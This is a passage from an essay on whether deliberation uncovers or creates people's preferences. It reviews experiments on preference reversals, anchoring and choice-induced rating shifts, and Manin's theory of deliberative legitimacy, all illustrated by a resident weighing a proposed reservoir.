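# Preferences Formed in Deliberation and the Limits of Predicting Them

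## Two accounts of what deliberation does to preferences

Deliberation is the weighing of information and reasons before a decision, alone or with others. People often say that talking a matter through helped them find out what they really thought. Standard economic theory rests on a similar assumption, described in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, that consumers already have preferences and reveal them through their choices. Many psychologists and behavioural economists hold instead that people form some of their preferences while answering, choosing or arguing. Deliberative democrats, who think that public decisions get their authority from public reasoning, make a related claim about whole populations. The political theorist Bernard Manin, for example, argued that legitimacy comes from the process that forms the people's will.

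The dispute matters to anyone who wants to know what people would conclude about a question before they deliberate. Planners and pollsters have long wanted to know this, and some researchers now try to find out by instructing language models to answer as a described person would. Predicting the conclusion is like estimating an unmeasured quantity if deliberation uncovers a view people already hold, but it is harder to say what is being predicted if deliberation creates the view.

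### Ana and the reservoir

Suppose a water authority proposes to flood a valley to build a reservoir. The reservoir would supply a city downstream that runs short of water in dry summers, but it would cover a few dozen houses, some orchards and several miles of river. Ana moved to the valley for work six years ago and has never followed water policy. When an official asks her whether the authority should go ahead, she truthfully says that she has no idea. Over the next three weekends she reads the briefing papers, listens to hydrologists and farmers, argues with her neighbours, and comes to oppose the reservoir.

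On one account, she cared about the river before anyone asked, and deliberation uncovered this. A map on the second weekend shows the waterline well above the river path, and this upsets her more than the loss of her house does. She remembers that she walks there most evenings, and that last year she turned down a better job partly so as not to leave. A chapter of *When Values Conflict*, a 1976 collection of essays on environmental decisions, describes more generally how a person might not be conscious of a goal until analysis shows that pursuing their first priority would threaten it.

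On another account, Ana knew all along that she liked the river and that she did not want people in the city to go without water, but she had never had to weigh one against the other. She therefore has no memory to consult about how many dry summers a river path is worth. She learns that the city could mend its leaking pipes instead, slowly and at a higher price, and she decides that a city should try that before it floods a place where people live. Over the weekend she forms a rough rate of exchange between the two goods, where before she had none.

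A cost-benefit study could not have supplied it for her. Tribe, Schelling and Voss (1976), in the *Preface* to the same collection, argued that such a study presupposes agreement about the values that define costs and benefits, and about how to weigh the affected groups against each other. Their test case was the real dispute over the Tocks Island Dam and its reservoir, which had already lasted more than a decade. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, attributed the difficulty to a lack of experience. They described a continuum of goods that starts with groceries, which people have bought so often that a price expresses their preferences fairly well. Cars and homes are further along. At the far end, where Ana's valley belongs, are clean air and wilderness, for which people can have strong values but no monetary expression of them.

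Both accounts can be true of the same people. The Orme Dam in Arizona would have flooded most of the Fort McDowell reservation, home to a mainly Yavapai community. Federal law required the U.S. Bureau of Reclamation to compare the dam with alternatives, and some Yavapai thought the formal decision framework the bureau adopted misrepresented them. Espeland (1994), in *Legally Mediated Identity*, drew on fieldwork and a year as a social analyst in the bureau's study. She found that resisting the framework led residents to reinterpret their history and become more articulate about what made them distinct. In September 1981, nearly a hundred of them, about a quarter of the community, walked 32 miles to the state capitol and presented the march as a re-enactment of the army's brutal removal of the Yavapai in 1875.

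The residents' attachment to the land was older than any impact statement. But if Espeland is right, the position they took to the capitol was partly new, and they formed it in reaction to the particular way the bureau put its questions. Nobody can tell from a single case how they would have expressed their views if the bureau had asked differently.

### Three umpires

In 1990, the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler used a joke about three baseball umpires to lay out the possible accounts of preferences. The first umpire says he calls balls and strikes as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic's 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*, opens with this joke.

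Tversky and Thaler matched each umpire with a view of values. On the first view, values exist, as body temperature does, and people perceive and report them as well as they can, possibly with bias. On the second, people know their values directly, the way they know the multiplication table. On the third, people commonly construct their values while someone is eliciting them.

The second umpire's view, that people know their preferences as they know their times tables, fits Ana poorly. On that view, the three weekends could teach her about pipes and rainfall but nothing about herself, which would not explain why the map upset her. The first umpire's view fits better, because it allows deliberation to give her a more accurate sense of preferences she already has. Economists have a version of this view. *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2018) takes up Charles Plott's 1996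 suggestion that people may not know their tastes until they discover them by consuming things. This is a reasonable account of someone trying a new dish, but it fits a reservoir less well, because Ana cannot try out flooding the valley before deciding whether she wants it.

Tversky and Thaler thought their evidence best fitted the view that people construct preferences when asked for them. That evidence came mostly from preference reversals, in which people choose one bet but put a higher price on another. Slovic agrees, but limits his claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as careers, homes and surgical treatments. For these, he argues, people do not read their preferences off a "master list". His claim does not settle whether someone who has drunk coffee for thirty years constructs a preference for it each morning. Some marketing researchers think their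 field has applied the constructive view too broadly. *The Synthesis of Preference* argues that it may have, and that lasting dispositions are pervasive in consumer choice.

### Causing a view and being part of it

The third umpire's boast is ambiguous. His call makes the pitch officially a strike under the rules, but the ball crosses the plate at the same height whatever he calls. Psychologists who talk about constructing preferences usually mean the more ordinary claim that asking a question changes what goes on in the person who answers.

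Ron Mallon's *Naturalistic Approaches to Social Construction* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) distinguishes causal from constitutive construction. X causally constructs Y if X causes Y to exist or persist, or controls the properties typical of Y's kind. X constitutively constructs Y if, because of what Y is, nothing can be a Y without some conceptual or social activity of X's. Watches are made by people who have the concept of a watch, but it is possible, though wildly unlikely, that an object with the same inner workings had always lain on a heath. A cocktail party could not exist independently of people's concepts in this way, because on the philosopher John Searle's account, a gathering is a cocktail party only if the people there take it to be one.

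Mallon is writing about social kinds such as money or race, so the definitions need some adapting for Ana. On the causal reading, deliberation produces her view as training produces a skill, and something else might in principle have produced the same view. On the constitutive reading, having settled the question is part of holding the view, so if a surgeon rewired her overnight to say the same words and cast the same vote, she would not yet have a considered view about the reservoir.

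The two readings have very different consequences for prediction. A coach can forecast how fast a runner will be after a season's training, even though the training produces the speed. Likewise, the fact that deliberation causes a preference does not by itself prevent anyone from predicting it. Only the constitutive reading implies that something is missing until Ana settles what she prefers.

### Terms, and a test

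A *preference* is a person's ranking of options. In utility theory, a person's preferences are also complete, meaning that for any two options she prefers one or is indifferent between them, and transitive, meaning that if she prefers x to y and y to z, she prefers x to z. On the first day Ana's preferences are not complete. She does not rank the reservoir above or below the valley, and she is not indifferent between them either. If the authority added a small benefit to one option, an indifferent person would then prefer that option, but Ana would still say that she has no idea.

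A *considered view* is the view a person holds after weighing information and reasons. Ana has one after the third weekend. Her *reflective verdict* is the view she would reach after adequate deliberation, whether or not she deliberates. If there is such a verdict, she has one on the first day too. *Extrapolation* means inferring the reflective verdict from facts about her, such as her walks, her age or what similar people concluded, without her deliberating. Its most ambitious form is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought longer.

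An *admissible process* is any way of deliberating that meets stated standards, such as balanced information and freedom from coercion. Gregory and colleagues set a precedent by proposing to judge a survey by its procedure, because they thought people have no existing monetary value for a wetland that a survey could match. They compared the survey designer to an architect more than an archaeologist. In their view, a survey should, among other things, respect the many dimensions on which people value a place, keep refusals low, and leave out whatever is legally or ethically irrelevant.

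These terms let us tell discovery from construction without access to Ana's thoughts. The test is based on the principle of procedure invariance, which Slovic explains with scales. Whether we compare two stones on a pan balance or weigh each on a sliding scale, the same stone comes out heavier. If the two methods disagreed, it would be unclear what it meant to call one stone heavier. Similarly, deliberation discovers a verdict to the extent that the verdict stays the same across admissible processes, and *process dependence* is the extent to which it differs.

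Some arithmetic makes "to the extent" less vague. Let *q* be the share of admissible processes that would leave Ana opposed to the reservoir, with the rest leaving her in favour. Two processes drawn at random then give different results with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). If *q* is 1, the results never differ, and her opposition is fully discovered. If *q* is 0.9, they differ 18% of the time, and if *q* is 0.5, they differ half the time, which is the maximum for a yes-or-no question. The probability depends on how one counts and weights the processes, and no method is obviously right, so it is better used as an aid to thought than as a precise measurement.

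A 1979 experiment described by Gregory and colleagues shows that a single answer can pass the test in one respect and fail it in another. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people how serious a death from each of 34 causes was for society, as a multiple of a standard loss. The standard loss was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for the other, yet the two groups gave nearly the same multiples. For a death from alcohol the averages were 0.91 and 0.89, and across all the causes the two groups' answers correlated at 0.94. The groups therefore agreed closely about which deaths were worse, and by how much, but their answers implied dollar values that differed by a factor of about a hundred. Gregory and colleagues allow that there may be other explanations, but the natural reading is that people already had the ranking in mind and took the dollar figure from the question.

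The test also clears up a confusion about what "constructed" means. In *Values and preferences*, Warren, McGraw and Van Boven (2011) distinguish two meanings: that a preference changes with context, or that a person calculates it when choosing. They argue that people always construct their preferences in the first sense, because context affects nearly everything about a choice. How much people construct them in the second sense depends on their goals, experience and mental limits. A result can be calculated on the spot without changing with context, as when someone multiplies 17 by 24 and gets 408 wherever they do it. If Ana calculates her verdict in this way, it is new to her but still counts as discovered under the test.

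The test can also classify a view as "discovered" when it did not exist before, because every admissible process might build the same view in Ana from scratch. This hardly matters to a forecaster, who needs only stability, but it matters a good deal to someone who thinks Ana has to settle her view herself. The test can make the opposite error if Ana's verdict varies only because some processes measure an existing view badly, which is how the first umpire would explain any disagreement between two processes. The only protection is to fix the standards of admissibility before seeing any verdicts, because standards strict enough to admit a single process let every verdict pass, while lax ones let almost none through.

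Ana can't go through two different processes from the same starting point, so researchers have to send similar people through different processes and compare the groups. A difference larger than chance would produce is good evidence of process dependence. Finding no such difference is weaker evidence of discovery, because 60% of each group might end up opposed even if many individuals would have switched sides in the other group.

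### The argument against predicting considered views

The case against replacing deliberation with prediction runs as follows.

1. People form their considered views, at least in part, by taking part in deliberation. (Empirical.)
2. Having settled the question is part of holding a considered view, so a prediction made without anyone's participation has no considered view as its object. (Conceptual.)
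3. If the deliberation never takes place, the prediction describes a view that may never exist. (This follows from 2.)
4. If the deliberation does take place, the prediction interferes with it, by stopping people from forming the view or by steering which view they form. (Empirical.)
5. A decision made in people's name should rest on views that they hold and that they formed without such interference. (Moral.)
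6. So a prediction cannot stand in for deliberation when somebody decides in people's name. (Conclusion.)

Experiments bear most directly on premise 1, which can be true to different degrees for different parts of one view. The premise looks strong for Ana's trade-off between the river and the city's water, but weak for her attachment to the river.

Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1. Tomorrow's rain will form tomorrow, but that does not make today's forecast any less accurate. Premise 2 needs the constitutive reading, which evidence about causes cannot establish. Even if premise 2 is true, a defender of extrapolation can reply to premise 3 that the prediction was about a reflective verdict rather than a considered view, and that Ana can have a reflective verdict even if the authority cancels all three weekends. How good this reply is depends on *q*, because there is a definite verdict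 to predict when *q* is near 1 but none when *q* is 0.5. In the latter case, a careful forecaster could still report that Ana might go either way.

Premise 4 is too strong. A forecaster could write the prediction down, seal it in an envelope and open it after the third weekend. It would then describe a view Ana really came to hold, without having interfered with anything. The premise holds only if someone learns the prediction earlier. The authority might read it and call off the meetings because it already has its answer, or Ana might stop thinking after reading that most people like her end up opposed. How often either happens is an empirical question.

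The remaining premise, the moral one, is more important to the argument than its late position suggests. An authority that has to decide within days could accept the first four steps and still think that a good prediction of what residents would conclude after deliberating is a better guide than a poll of their views beforehand.

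## Do questions and choices create the preferences they measure?

Most of the experimental evidence that people form preferences while answering questions comes from small choices, such as those involving bets for a few dollars, chocolates, computer keyboards, and imaginary job offers. These are useful because an experimenter can keep the options fixed, change only how the question is asked, and see whether the answers change.

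Let *C*(B) be the price a person puts on a bet B, the sum she says she would just as soon have as the bet. Procedure invariance holds for bets if, for every sum X, she chooses B over X exactly when *C*(B) is more than X, and is indifferent exactly when the two are equal. If procedure invariance holds, and if her preferences are transitive and she prefers more money to less, then whenever she chooses one bet over another, she also puts a higher price on the bet she chose.

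### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

One bet gives a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and a 1 in 36 chance of losing $1. Its expected value, the average result over many plays, is (35 × 4 − 1 × 1)/36, or about $3.86. A second bet gives an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and a 25 in 36 chance of losing $1.50, so its expected value is (11 × 16 − 25 × 1.50)/36, or about $3.85. Many people choose the first bet, which is nearly certain to pay. Yet when they are later asked to price each bet separately for sale, they set a higher price on the second.

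Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) predicted this pattern before testing for it in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. In their first experiment, 173 students chose between bets in pairs, did an hour of other work, and then priced the bets one at a time. Every time 127 of them chose a near-certain bet over a long shot, they later priced the long shot higher. Students rarely chose the long shot and then priced the near-certain bet higher, and 144 never did. The students also rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose. These ratings averaged about 3 out of 4 whether or not the students went on to reverse themselves, so they were not just choosing at random between bets they liked equally.

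The explanation is that a price and a prize are both sums of money, so people pricing a bet start from the prize and adjust downwards for the odds and the possible loss. For the near-certain bet, they start at $4 and need to take off only a few cents. For the long shot, they start at $16 and would have to take off three quarters of it to get near the expected value, but most stop too early. Someone who halves the prize, thinking this is cautious, asks for $8. One participant defended such a price by saying it was less than half of what he could win, although his chance of winning was only 7 in 36. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point and can compare the odds directly.

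A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, gave this explanation more support. People chose the near-certain bet 73% of the time when the long shot carried the bigger possible loss and 34% of the time when it carried the smaller one, but the losses had no such effect on their prices. The relative size of the prizes correlated at 0.55 with how many people priced the long shot higher, but at −0.03 with how many chose the near-certain bet. So the participants were using different facts about the same bets when choosing and when pricing.

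Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether carelessness alone could explain these inconsistencies. They assumed that a person truly prefers the near-certain bet with probability *p*, the same in both tasks, and that people misreport their preferences at some fixed rate in each. To fit the first experiment, *p*(1 − *p*) would have to be 0.295, but its maximum is 0.25, when *p* is one half. At that value, the two kinds of inconsistency should be equally common, whatever the error rates. The kind Lichtenstein and Slovic had predicted made up 42.5% of responses, and the other kind 3.1%.

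In a third experiment, they also tried to argue people out of these reversals. Fourteen men played for real winnings of up to $8, answered every question three times, and got a reminder of their earlier answers before the last round. Eleven still reversed at least once, and the experimenter then explained the inconsistency to each. If that failed, he described a "money pump". Suppose a man prices the long shot at $7 and the near-certain bet at $4, but would rather play the near-certain bet. The experimenter sells him the long shot for $7, lets him swap it for the bet he prefers, and buys that one back for $4. The man now has no bet and $3 less, and the trades can begin again. Six of the eleven changed an answer after a little persuasion and three more after hearing about the money pump. Two refused to change anything and insisted that both answers showed how they really felt.

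The researchers then took the experiment to the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where a professional dealer ran it for ten weeks. The players included a sheep rancher, an Air Force pilot and seven dealers. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972; journal version 1973) reports 229 occasions on which a player chose the near-certain bet from a favourable pair. On 185 of these (81%), the player then priced the long shot higher.

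The casino study also included bets that lose money on average, which help to test why players ask high prices for long shots. If players hope to get more for these bets, or would rather play than sell, they should overprice unfavourable long shots too. But if they start from the largest sum in view, they would start from the large loss in an unfavourable long shot and should price it too low. In 76% of the cases where players chose the unfavourable long shot, they priced it below its partner. The researchers had to leave out 182 of the 530 unfavourable pairs, mostly because the two prices differed in sign, so this figure is less secure than the first.

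### Economists try to remove the effect

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott saw that these results threatened the theory of choice as a whole, and set out to discredit them as applied to economics. As Slovic recounts, they designed their 1979 study, *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, to address thirteen criticisms and possible artefacts. They paid special incentives, let participants say they were indifferent, and controlled for the order of the tasks and for bargaining habits. Economists ran the sessions because participants might behave oddly if they knew the experimenters were psychologists. The reversals persisted. Other economists raised the stakes, or put the money on the desk in front of the participant, and still found many reversals.

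*The causes of preference reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 1990) reports a later experiment that located the inconsistency more exactly. Suppose the man who priced the long shot at $7 and the near-certain bet at $4 is offered a choice between each bet and $5. If he takes the $5 over the long shot, he had overpriced the long shot. If he takes the near-certain bet over the $5, he had underpriced that bet. If he instead takes the long shot over $5, and $5 over the near-certain bet, his choices are circular, because he also prefers the near-certain bet to the long shot. The inconsistency would then lie in his choices and not in the way the experimenter asked. Only 10% of the reversals were circular. The other 90% were failures of procedure invariance, and overpriced long shots alone explained nearly two thirds of all the reversals.

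If a question about money makes people give too much weight to money, then non-cash prizes should weaken the effect. Slovic reports that reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like a dinner for two or a week's cinema pass. The effect also appears without gambling. Tversky and colleagues offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. People chose the earlier payment 74% of the time, but 75% of the time they gave the later one a higher immediate cash value.

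Nearly all of this is compatible with the view that people already have preferences and report them with errors. On that view, a choice shows what a person wants, and a price misstates it in a known way. But the experiments do not establish that choices are accurate. Slovic says explicitly that "overpricing" refers to the direction of a gap between two answers and doesn't imply that the choice is the true preference. People may be giving too much weight to the odds when they choose.

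### Prices from a Social Security number

In preference reversals, two ways of asking produce conflicting answers. Other experiments kept the way of asking the same and added an irrelevant number. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reports one in which 55 business students looked at six products, including a cordless keyboard, a box of Belgian chocolates and two bottles of wine. The students first said whether they would buy each product at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their Social Security number, which are effectively random. Then they stated the most they would pay for it. Chance determined whether a sale went through and which of the two answers it was based on, so both answers could cost them money.

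Students whose digits were in the top fifth of the class would pay $56 for the keyboard on average, while those in the bottom fifth would pay $16. Across the six products, the correlation between the digits and the stated prices ranged from 0.32 to 0.52. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. They could rank similar products but did not seem to know what each was worth to them in dollars.

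Ariely and colleagues explain the combination in steps. Suppose a student would think anything from $5 to $30 reasonable for the ordinary wine, and anything from $10 to $50 for the better one. Her digits are 25, so the form asks whether she would pay $25 for the ordinary bottle. That price falls within her range, so her existing preferences don't determine the answer, but she has to give one and says yes. To stay consistent with that answer, she must later price the ordinary bottle at $25 or more and the better one higher. An economist who saw only those later prices would find them orderly and might conclude that they came from stable preferences.

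The next experiment used something nobody sells, to rule out the possibility that the students were only guessing at shop prices. The researchers played 132 people a 30-second, high-pitched scream over headphones. They asked some whether they would hypothetically listen to it again for a payment of 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Over nine rounds, everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept to hear more of the noise. Those who had heard the higher figure asked for about 60 cents on average, those who had heard the lower one for about 40, and those who had heard neither for about 44. Ariely and colleagues report that the effect did not shrink as people gained experience of the noise. In a later paper, *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, they argue that people sometimes have no prior sense of whether an experience is good or bad, even after sampling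 it.

Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated parts of the 2003 work in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (2014). They found some anchoring, but much less than the original study, according to an online outline of their article, *Maniadis, Tufano, and List (2014) on Anchoring Effects* (2015). They also gave a general reason for caution about first results, which a hypothetical example illustrates. If one surprising hypothesis in ten is true, and experiments detect a true one 80% of the time and wrongly confirm a false one 5% of the time, then a first positive result is correct with a probability of 0.08/(0.08 + 0.045), or 64%. A second, independent success would raise that to about 97%.

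Whether the 2014 experiment counts as a failure to replicate is disputed. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) argued in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on their statistics blog Data Colada, that the new results were entirely consistent with the old ones. This is possible because a small experiment can produce an estimate so imprecise that it is compatible with both no effect and the full original effect. A 2021 meta-analysis by Lunzheng Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides pooled the literature on anchors and prices and found a moderate effect on average. Irrelevant numbers therefore probably do affect prices, but we shouldn't expect them to routinely triple the price of a keyboard.

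### How a leaning changes the reasons for it

The form of a question or an irrelevant number can change what a person values, and so can her own decision, even before she has finished making it. In *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction* (2004), Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak asked students to imagine that they were looking for marketing jobs. The students rated how desirable features of a job would be, such as a private office or a long commute, and how much weight each should have. They then received imaginary offers from two department stores. Splendor offered a short commute and a private office, but low pay and little holiday. Bonnie's Best offered the reverse.

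In the first experiment, the researchers put one store in a lively part of town and the other in a dull industrial district, which led most students to choose the store in the lively area. When Splendor had the good location, 92% chose it. The students then rated the original features again. Those who had chosen Splendor now valued private offices and short commutes more, and valued the features on which Bonnie's Best was ahead, such as holidays, less. Those who had chosen Bonnie's Best changed their ratings in the opposite direction. The stores' locations gave the students no reason to value these other features differently.

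Constraint satisfaction, the theory behind the experiment, treats a decision as a network with two-way links between considerations and the options they favour. At first the considerations conflict and neither option is clearly ahead. Then something tips the balance slightly towards one of them. This leaning feeds back along the links, strengthening the considerations that support it and weakening those against it, which strengthens the leaning further. This continues until the network is stable, by which point one option looks clearly better to the person and most of their reasons support it.

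In Leon Festinger's older theory of cognitive dissonance, people also bring their attitudes into line with their choices, but only after they have committed themselves. To distinguish the two theories, researchers ran a second experiment in which they removed the difference in location and told the students to hold off deciding, because another company might buy one of the stores and cancel its vacancies. The students rated the features again while they waited. Those who later chose Bonnie's Best had already shifted from −0.07 to −0.22, most of the way to their final score of −0.27. But those who later chose Splendor had hardly shifted, so the evidence for a shift before commitment comes from only half of the sample.

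These shifts do not seem to last. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) repeated the job choice with 28 students, told them a week later that both firms had moved out of state, and asked for the ratings again. The ratings had returned roughly to where they started. In a second experiment, with 82 students and two pairs of jobs, the ratings of three of the four groups of choosers returned to their starting point within about 15 minutes. Finding no significant difference from the starting ratings is weak evidence in a sample of 28, and none of the students had an actual job at stake. Even so, the shifts faded surprisingly fast. Simon and colleagues describe them as amplifying preferences people already had, and say that neither these studies nor similar earlier ones found any reversals.

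If they are right, the process may matter less to a forecaster than it first appears. Suppose Ana leans slightly against the reservoir on the first weekend, and the feedback turns this into firm opposition by the third. A forecast based on her initial leaning would get the direction right and only underestimate the strength. It would go wrong if her leaning depended on an accident, such as which speaker came first, because the feedback would then turn that accidental leaning into a confident, well-reasoned view.

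### Does choosing something make people like it more?

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate eight household articles, such as a toaster and a coffee maker, and then let each woman choose one of two of these articles to take home. When the women rated everything again, they rated the article they had chosen higher than before and the one they had turned down lower. The effect was larger when the two articles had similar initial ratings. Brehm took this as evidence for dissonance theory, which holds that a hard choice leaves a person uncomfortably aware of the good points of what she gave up, and that she can ease this discomfort by thinking less of the rejected option.

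Hundreds of later studies copied the design before Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that it has a statistical flaw. Suppose a hundred women each rate the toaster and the coffee maker at 6. Ratings are imprecise, and half of these women really value the toaster at 7 and the coffee maker at 5, while the other half value them the other way round. Each woman picks the one she really prefers. If her second ratings are more accurate, she gives a 7 to what she chose and a 5 to what she rejected, even though she hasn't changed her mind. Her choice reflected a preference she already had, but an experimenter who sorts the second ratings by choice mistakes that preference for a change.

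To correct for this flaw, Chen and Risen added a group that rates everything twice before choosing. The choice can't have influenced the second rating, so any spread that appears in this group must come from the flaw. They did find such a spread, so only the *extra* spread among people who choose after the first rating and before the second can count as an effect of choosing.

Much of the older literature therefore overstated its case. But when Maya Enisman and colleagues (2021) pooled the experiments that had removed the flaw, they still found a small to moderate effect of choosing on later ratings. Choices both reveal preferences and change them, and Brehm's original design could not separate the two.

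### The case for discovery

Plott later used the evidence he had gathered with Grether to argue for the other side. In 1996 he proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people discover their tastes in stages. Someone facing an unfamiliar task at first responds impulsively and partly at random. With repetition, real incentives and feedback, her choices become stable and come to reflect what she wants. In the last stage, she also takes into account that other people are behaving sensibly. If so, a student who prices a strange bet once, with a few cents at stake, is in the first stage, and her inconsistent answers are weak evidence about whether she has preferences.

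Plott's view has good support. Raising the stakes did little by itself, but Slovic reports that two experiments eliminated preference reversals. Both placed people in markets with repeated rounds, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. One was by Grether himself, with James Cox. Their paper, *The preference reversal phenomenon* (1996), presents the study as an attempt to explain why market experiments and experiments on individual choice had given such different results. The work on job offers also supports Plott more than its titles suggest, because if ratings return to their old level within a quarter of an hour, that level must have existed beforehand.

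The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson made a related case in 2008 for what he called inherent preferences, dispositions that exist before anyone offers the product and may lie dormant until someone does. The question in his title is whether a buyer will like a "medium" pillow. A shopper who sees soft, medium and firm pillows side by side may well choose the medium one as a compromise, and an experimenter can change her choice by changing the other options. But she will then sleep on the pillow for years, and whether her neck hurts doesn't depend on the display. Most experiments on preference construction end at the choice, so they measure how the display affects what people choose but not how using the product affects whether they like it.

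Both arguments treat stability as a sign that a preference was there all along. *Constructing Stable Preferences*, by Hoeffler and Ariely, gives a reason to doubt this. They also used unpleasant noises, because they wanted a domain in which nobody had experience. Each noise had a loudness, a length and a number of points. The 84 participants could earn the points by listening, and the points determined most of their pay. One group only read descriptions of the noises, a second also heard them, a third chose between pairs in which one noise was plainly the better deal, and a fourth had to make real trade-offs, such as a louder noise for more points. Preferences developed and became stable fastest in the group that faced trade-offs. Two further studies found that making a choice, and making repeated choices, also increased stability.

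Plott could say that these people were discovering how much they dislike loudness compared with length. Hoeffler and Ariely prefer to say that people construct their preferences when they are new to something and that the preferences then consolidate, so each camp is right some of the time. Both accounts predict that answers will settle with practice, so we can only tell them apart by checking whether people who start in different places settle in the same place. In the experiment with the scream, the groups that had heard 10 cents and 50 cents both gave orderly answers about the same noise, but at different levels, and experience did not bring them together. The experiment had only nine rounds in 25 minutes, though, and Plott might expect more convergence over months.

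The disappearance of reversals in markets is open to a similar doubt. Someone with no prior view of what either bet is worth to her would soon bring her prices and choices into line if she lost money every time they disagreed. She could lower her price for the long shot or start choosing it, and either change would end the reversals. Penalties for inconsistency therefore show that people can become consistent, but not whether they do so by finding a preference or by adopting one and sticking to it. This also complicates what economists call preference purification, the attempt to recover a person's real preferences by correcting her mistakes, since there may be several consistent sets of answers and nothing in her behaviour to show which one reflects her real preferences.

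### From bets to public questions

The finding most likely to carry over to Ana and the reservoir is that the form of the answer matters, because public bodies routinely ask for different kinds of answer. They may ask residents whether a valley should be flooded, which is a choice, or how much compensation would make up for it, which is a price. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested in their casino report that the sum a plaintiff asks for may influence juries too much in injury cases, as the prize does gamblers. Either question about the valley could appear in a fair and balanced consultation. If residents vote against the reservoir but name sums that the authority could easily pay, the two answers conflict even though both come from admissible processes.

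Anchoring applies less directly to deliberation. Any sensible standard for deliberation would exclude a Social Security number, so the fact that one can move a price is not by itself a case of process dependence. But it does show how little basis a stated price may have. Rankings held up much better than prices, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to predict a vote rather than a valuation, but most of that evidence compares similar things, such as two wines. Ana has to compare a river with a city's water supply. Among the business students, the fifth with the lowest digits would pay slightly more for the chocolates than for the trackball ($9.55 against $8.64), while the fifth with the highest would pay less for the chocolates ($20.64 against $26.18). With about eleven students in each group, this reversal may well be chance, and the experiment was not designed to test comparisons between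 unlike things, which a public question requires.

People are supposed to discover their preferences through repeated choices with feedback, but politics mostly lacks these conditions. Citizens can't decide again and again whether to dam the same valley and see the result each time. If Plott is right that inexperienced people respond partly at random, his theory implies that most citizens never get enough experience with dams to stop doing so.

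There are also reasons to expect considered views to be firmer than the prices people put on bets. A student who prices a bet at $8 rather than $4 has no particular reason to defend, but Ana can say why a city should mend its pipes first, and her neighbours will object if her reason is bad. She may have moral commitments that rule out some answers from the start. She also has three weekends, which is long enough for shifts that last 15 minutes to fade. But Simon and colleagues warn that their findings apply to decisions people put behind them, and they expect different results for decisions people keep returning to. Ana will walk past the proposed waterline most evenings, and each time she may go over her reasons again and strengthen her support for whichever side she is on.

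Grether and Plott feared that if optimisation fails in "the simplest of human choices", it fails everywhere, but simple choices may be a poor guide to harder ones. A choice between two bets is simple because little is at stake and few considerations apply, which may be why the wording of the question influences the answer so much. A harder question gives people more to work out, and so more to construct, but it also involves more of what they already care about. Experiments with bets and keyboards cannot show which of these matters more in a decision such as whether to flood a valley.

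## Why deliberative democrats say the public will is formed in discussion

Political theorists, unlike psychologists, came to the question of formed preferences by asking what gives a collective decision authority over the people who voted against it. A traditional answer is that the decision expresses the will of the people. That answer is hard to defend if the residents of Ana's valley have no settled will about the reservoir until they have discussed it. Bernard Manin proposed a replacement in an essay published in French in 1985 and in English in 1987.

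### Manin's argument

Manin starts from a premise he shares with most liberals, that a decision that binds everyone must rest in some way on the wills of the individuals it binds. Someone who thinks the dam would be legitimate simply because the best hydrologists favour it rejects that premise, and so has no reason to accept the rest of his argument.

Manin assumes that citizens begin deliberating without fully formed wills, whereas in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's account they come to the assembly already knowing what they want, and the assembly only has to count their votes. For Manin, citizens start with some wishes and some information, but the wishes often conflict in ways they haven't noticed, and on most public questions they have no complete ranking of the options. They get closer to one by exchanging reasons. Someone points out that a proposal would mean giving up other things they want,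 and they revise their ranking or, occasionally, their aims.

If people have no finished will before they deliberate, a decision can't become legitimate by matching it. Manin concludes that legitimacy comes from the process by which individuals form their wills. He called law the result of general deliberation, whereas Rousseau had called it the expression of the general will. Niesen (2025), in a *Book Review* of Manin's collected essays, describes this as moving the formation of individual wills from before deliberation to after it. Manin thought people would still disagree after discussion and would vote, rather than merge their wills into a single collective one.

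The premise about incomplete rankings is true of Ana, but not of everyone in the valley. A farmer whose family has grown apricots there for three generations may arrive with a complete ranking and go home with the same one. His vote counts as much as Ana's, so the decision rests partly on a will that discussion did not form. Manin could reply that the farmer has at least exposed his ranking to attack and kept it, but in that case discussion only tested his will and did not form it.

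Manin's argument also needs the premise that the right kind of process can confer authority, and an account of which processes qualify. If no prior will exists, legitimacy can't come from one, but it could still come from the quality of the outcome, or the decision could lack legitimacy.

The remark most relevant to forecasting is one Niesen takes from the 1987 essay, where Manin suggested that deliberation produces what voters would have liked to say and do if they had known the opposing evidence earlier. That is close to this report's definition of a reflective verdict. If Ana would have said the same thing on the first day had she known about the pipes, then deliberation supplied her with evidence, and someone who knew both her and the evidence might have worked out her answer in advance.

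### What Elster, Habermas, Cohen and Sunstein add

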